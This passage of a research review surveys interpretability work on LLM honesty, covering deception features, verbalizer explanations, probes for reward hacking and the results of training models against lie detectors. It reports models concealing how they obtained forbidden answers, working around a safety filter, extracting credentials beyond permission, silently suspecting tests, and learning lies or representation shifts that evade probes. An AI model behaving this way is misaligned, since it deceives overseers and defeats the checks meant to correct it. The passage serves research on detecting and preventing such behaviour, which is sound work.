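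In the other case, the model was forbidden to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably saw the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened the margin of error to make the result "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

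These are among the best examples of unprompted concealment because the model took steps to hide something specific. Anthropic found only a few such cases and did not see this behaviour in the final version of the model. But the internal evidence adds less than it seems to. In the database case, the model had already written in its reasoning that it wanted to avoid looking suspicious, so someone reading that reasoning could have caught the concealment without an SAE. Anthropic reports which features were active in the two cover-ups, but not whether suppressing them would have made the model disclose what it had done.

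A third transcript shows why active features alone can't establish whether a model thinks it is doing something wrong. A safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model agreed with the filter's decision, then left a gap in the script and a comment telling the user to add the setting. Features for secrecy, evasion and breaking policy were active as it wrote this, yet the verbalizer described the model as thinking that the workaround was legitimate. Anthropic suggests that the features track getting around a check, whether or not the model considers it wrong.

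### Deception features that come too late

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case that shows what a graph can add. The researchers gave the model a tool that returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

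The attribution graph suggested otherwise. The model had already computed 491 while processing the question. When it reported the tool's result, attention to the tool's output promoted 492, but attention to the earlier calculation promoted 491 more strongly. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491, so it seems to have represented the statement as misleading only after making it.

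This is a problem for detectors that average activations over a whole reply. Such a detector could reasonably flag this reply, because the statement is false and the model apparently comes to represent it as false. But a researcher who traced the deception features would find the parts of the model that detected the falsehood, not the parts that produced it. If the model had gone on to defend the number, its later statements could have been lies even though the original wasn't.

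### Why there is no single dishonesty dial

Steering a feature at a single strength can give a misleading picture of it, as happened with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature in Qwen. Anthropic found the same problem with features for misconduct. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Turning this feature down made the model use only ordinary methods. Turning it up also made the model search for credentials less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

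In some other settings, for which Anthropic doesn't give figures, turning the feature up moderately made the misconduct more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that such features have a dual role. They bring a forbidden action to mind and also mark it as bad. Some invented numbers show how these effects could combine:

| Feature strength | Model considers the act | Refuses once it has considered it | Does it |
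|---|---|---|---|
| Turned down | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Normal | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Turned up a little | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Turned up a lot | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Researchers would call this a feature for good behaviour if they tested only the highest strength, but a feature for misconduct if they tested only a small increase. A developer who turned it up slightly to make the model more careful could make the model behave worse.

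The curve also makes circuits harder to find. Near its peak, slightly increasing or decreasing the feature has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Attribution patching relies on the gradient, so it would rank the feature as unimportant where large changes to it matter most. A similar curve might explain why strengthening the supposed deception features in Qwen3-4B made the model reveal its secret word, though the change may simply have disrupted the model.

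Nobody has traced the second half of this mechanism. Anthropic refers to a "guilt/refusal circuit", but the evidence for it is the model's behaviour and a weak similarity between directions. The ten emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but the closest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13.

Features with no obvious connection to wrongdoing also affected behaviour. When Anthropic steered an early version of the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions, the model deliberated less and more often took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or a perfectionist character had the opposite effect. These experiments did not test honesty, but deliberation could also affect whether a model conceals something, and a circuit containing only features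 about deception would leave that influence out.

### Reading concealed aims without a circuit

The verbalizer is half of a *natural language autoencoder*, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced in May. It works like an SAE but represents activations as text instead of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the text has to contain information about the original. Nobody has to choose concepts or label lies in advance.

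Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to safety tests. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about the engineer. In a run where Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer and voiced no suspicion, the explanation still described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of destructive coding, the explanations indicated 16% of the time that Claude was aware of being tested, though Claude never mentioned it. They indicated the same on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

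When a model suspects a test and keeps quiet about it, unprompted deception becomes harder to study. If the model behaves well because of that suspicion, researchers will find even fewer examples of deception, and the ones they do find may come from models that didn't take the situation seriously. Keeping quiet about the suspicion isn't a lie, and may not even mislead anyone if nobody asks.

Anthropic also tried the method on another model with the same sort of hidden motivation as the one that favored chocolate. An automated auditor given the explanations identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the explanations, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

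The explanations can also be wrong, sometimes describing details that aren't in the text, such as a white jacket that nobody mentioned. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the transcript, but an invented motive is harder to check. A good reconstruction shows that the explanation carries information about the activation, but some of its sentences may still be false. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The process also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

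Probes take much less work, and several groups, including Goodfire, have trained them to detect reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for signs of it while the model is still writing, because the finished output may not reveal it.

It isn't clear how much such probes add in practice. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, reports an experiment on cheating that anyone could confirm from the output. Reinforcement learning mostly produced lazy, obvious tricks that a simple check can catch without a probe. The cleverer, hidden tricks that would justify a probe almost never appeared during training, so training had almost no chance to reinforce them.

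## Does a circuit for honesty stay valid when the model is trained further?

A circuit for honesty might stay valid after one kind of further training and not another. Suppose researchers have established that a few attention heads determine whether the used-car seller misleads buyers. The developers may then train the model for something unrelated, such as negotiating in Spanish. They may remove the heads and train the model again. Or they may build a lie detector on the heads and reward the model for replies that the detector scores as honest.

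### Ordinary further training

The heads involved in a behaviour can stay involved through a good deal of further training, as the heads shared between sycophancy and factual errors did when Meta retrained Llama-3.1-70B. Probes seem less stable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) tested deception probes on four models after reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that earn a reward. The training never used the probes, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that their average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376, worse than guessing.

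A truth probe may have an AUROC below 0.5 because it learned to detect the rewarded answer, rather than because the model learned to hide the truth. In one experiment from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling the truth to allies and the opposite to rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. The true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same with allies, so the probe could have learned either one. They are always opposites with rivals, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is also an AUROC of 0.994 for the rewarded answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable, although this probe had about twice as many examples and may just have read a copy of the bit from the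 prompt.

Fitting a new probe after each round of training can also mislead. The same paper tried 14 versions of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes fitted separately to each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. A drop in a refitted probe's score can therefore come from the probe rather than the model. It makes sense to keep the old probe and test both probes on questions where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

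Fine-tuning can also raise probe scores. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that probes separated honest from dishonest conditions better after five models were fine-tuned on wrong answers, with AUROC increasing by 0.162 to 0.275. The probes may have been detecting traces of the fine-tuning, so the increase doesn't show that the models represent honesty more clearly.

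The equivalent check for a circuit is to repeat the interventions. If removing the same heads from the retrained seller no longer affects whether it misleads buyers, the old circuit is out of date, even if a probe still works well on those heads.

### Removing the circuit

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and then tested whether training could bring it back. GPT-4 supplied 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two of the model's MLP layers and scored each feature by

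score = (highest activation on false statements) / (average activation on true statements)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each cycle removed up to 50 of the top-scoring features, then trained the model for five passes through the false statements alone. There were ten cycles.

The model's deception score dropped sharply after each removal, then recovered during further training, often to above its starting level. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

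The experiment doesn't support much of that. The retraining taught the model to write false statements, so the recovery may be new learning rather than the return of an old ability. The score also compares a maximum with an average, so a feature that responds equally to true and false statements can still score well above 1. Perplexity rose mainly during the retraining, and training repeatedly on 1,000 false statements could raise it even without removing any features. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control. Retraining the model without removing any features would have been another.

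Kapelko's first attempt, which failed, may be more informative. Kapelko blocked the same features in every cycle, and perplexity rose as high as 120 after the first round of retraining. Kapelko's explanation is that even a few passes of training had changed the model's representations so much that the old feature dictionary no longer applied. A list of honesty features could go out of date in the same way.

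It is hard to draw conclusions about large models from one as small as DistilGPT-2. It may not represent many of the false statements as false, in which case writing them isn't lying. Large models probably have more redundancy, as Pandey's results at 70 billion parameters suggest, so they should recover a lost behaviour more easily. But recovery also requires training that favours the behaviour. Developers wouldn't normally train a model on lies after removing its circuit for lying. The danger is that they would train it on a task where lying happens to improve performance.

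### Training against a lie detector

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the seller could tell 100 lies about a car, and a detector catches 95 of them. If training penalises the lies that the detector catches, the model will stop telling those 95, but it can still profit from the other five. The detector will then raise no alarms whether the model has become honest or has switched to those five lies, so its silence, which was good evidence of honesty before training, is now almost worthless as evidence.

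The online post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares using a detector during training to natural selection. Training for new abilities keeps producing bad behaviours, and those the detector catches are removed, so over many rounds the behaviours that remain are those it misses.

Whether this happens depends on the details. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested it in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They counted a reply as deceptive only if it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, fitted to 5% of the data. They labelled the rest as if human raters preferred lies but could see the detector's warnings, scoring an undetected lie 2, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1.

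They compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of existing replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score best, so the model can learn by trial and error which replies the detector misses.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Lies among the trained model's replies |
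|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of replies when the catch rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, it increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The rewards suggest that the GRPO models were not just lying and hoping for the best. If the detector catches a fraction *t* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

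2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which beats the truthful reply's reward of 1 only if *t* is below one third. At a catch rate of 57%, indiscriminate lying would earn 0.29, so honesty would pay better. The models lied anyway because they had found lies that the detector missed.

The detector read the activations of the original model throughout, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. If a detector reads the activations of the model being trained, training can also change the representations the detector relies on. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such probes on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could cheat on coding tasks. When they penalised replies that the probe flagged, most runs still ended in cheating. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed,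 and its representations shifted away from the probe after cheating had become common.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that training against a probe could lead to either honesty or evasion. But their models shifted their representations to evade the probe when the training optimised directly against it, whereas Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty on the reward was enough to cause this shift. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged replies instead of penalising them, the shift disappeared, which suggests that the penalty had caused it. The model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed.

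None of these detectors was a traced circuit. A detector built on the parts of the model that produce a lie should be harder to evade than one that measures a side effect of lying, because the model would need another way to produce the lie. But backup heads show that models sometimes have one.

### Three replies to the argument

If developers use the circuit only for auditing and never in training, the model is under no direct pressure to evade it. For developers who do train on interpretability tools, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes evaluating the version of the model from before that training, and trusting the new version no more than the old one. This evaluation can't find problems that the later training created, though.

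Keeping a detector out of training may not fully protect it either. Wong and colleagues trained models against one language model that judged their replies, and that judge's accuracy on those runs fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%. These judges read text rather than activations, but two circuits or probes could share weaknesses in the same way. Developers can also accidentally make an audit a training target if they keep retraining a model until it passes.

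Cundy and Gleave's result with a 95% catch rate is good evidence that making honesty the easier path can work, and they recommend a rate above 90%. But a high score before training doesn't guarantee success. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made mistakes at random, and these did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, cheating earned about 0.8 on average, while trying to solve the problem earned about 1.25, so the model had a good reason to try.

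Making the task easier also helps. Without a detector, the model ended up cheating in every run on hard coding problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. In a medical setting, the model could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An ordinary probe penalty didn't reduce this sycophancy. Using a more sensitive probe, asking easier questions and discarding flagged replies together reduced it to the level of a model trained without that incentive, but slightly lowered performance. The same approach worked poorly for invented facts in biographies, because the probe detected only about 30% of the ones that emerged during training.

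In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success with false claims. Their probes read a frozen copy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, so training couldn't alter the representations that determined the reward. The probes rewarded the model for retracting or correcting claims that were probably false. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer of them in the first place. The rest came from corrections it made while writing, and from the effect of those corrections on later text. The reward probes worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations, so training against them hadn't broken them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but say that more training might change this. Many of the false claims were presumably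 honest mistakes, so a model with a strong incentive to lie would be a harder test.

**Limit how far the model can move.** GRPO usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. Training maximises

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the two models' predictions differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, Cundy and Gleave found that deception fell towards zero as they raised β. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

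This remedy depends on an honest reference model, and a model kept close to its reference can't learn much. Cundy and Gleave doubt it would be practical for the largest models, because developers are using ever smaller values of β to train reasoning models. Wong and colleagues found that strengthening the detector's own penalty suppressed more cheating but also pushed the representations further from the probe. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

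### Steering towards honesty at run time

Developers could instead leave the weights unchanged and steer the model towards honesty whenever it runs. This gives the model no training signal to evade. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) derived an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B either admits or conceals a mistake, depending on its instructions. Steering worked best around layer 26 of 80.

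The usual method adds the same vector at every token, which also disturbs tokens where nothing is wrong. Herbster and colleagues tried two alternatives that act only when a token's projection ρ onto the direction falls below a threshold *m*. *Target steering* moves the projection to a fixed value typical of honest replies. *Mirror steering* changes the activation to

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where *v* is the direction, with length one, and α sets the strength. If α is 1 and *m* is 0, a projection of −3 becomes 3, but one of −0.1 becomes only 0.1. Tokens close to the threshold therefore hardly change.

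On new scenarios where the prompt told the model to conceal a mistake, honesty scores rose from about 23 out of 100 to between 62 and 77, compared with about 93 for a model told to be honest. The same direction also worked in other settings:

| Test on Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Target steering | Mirror steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on the MASK benchmark | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games of *Among Us* won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
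| MASK honesty after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The scenarios used to find the direction differed only in an instruction to be truthful or to deflect, so steering could have worked on MASK by weakening the instruction to lie. The game is better evidence because its deceivers lie to win. But the 95% may overstate the effect on honesty, because target steering badly damaged this model's general ability, and impostors who play worse lose more often. Mirror steering did much less damage, which makes its 80% more convincing. The honest side also won more often when Herbster and colleagues steered a Qwen model.

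The damage shows in ordinary conversation. When a judge compared steered replies with unsteered ones, it preferred the steered reply only about 9% of the time with either uniform or target steering, and about 42% of the time with mirror steering, where 50% would mean no loss. Target steering did badly because ordinary text on this model often falls near or below the honesty threshold, so it made large changes to tokens that had nothing to do with lying.

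The financial fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40.7%. Steering made the model more honest but reduced this rate only to between 20% and 25%. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) similarly found that a model that handles images and text recovered substantially but not fully when steered, and that fine-tuning on a modest amount of harmless data worked better.

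Herbster and colleagues took their direction from the model before the financial fine-tuning, and it still worked afterwards. The direction also helped an automated investigator examine the models in AuditBench, a benchmark of models that hide behaviours they learned in training. With the direction, the investigator identified about 80 to 90% of these behaviours, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. So a direction from a trusted version of a model can remain useful after at least some kinds of further training. But nobody had trained these models against the direction itself, so it might stop working if developers rewarded a model for scoring well along it.
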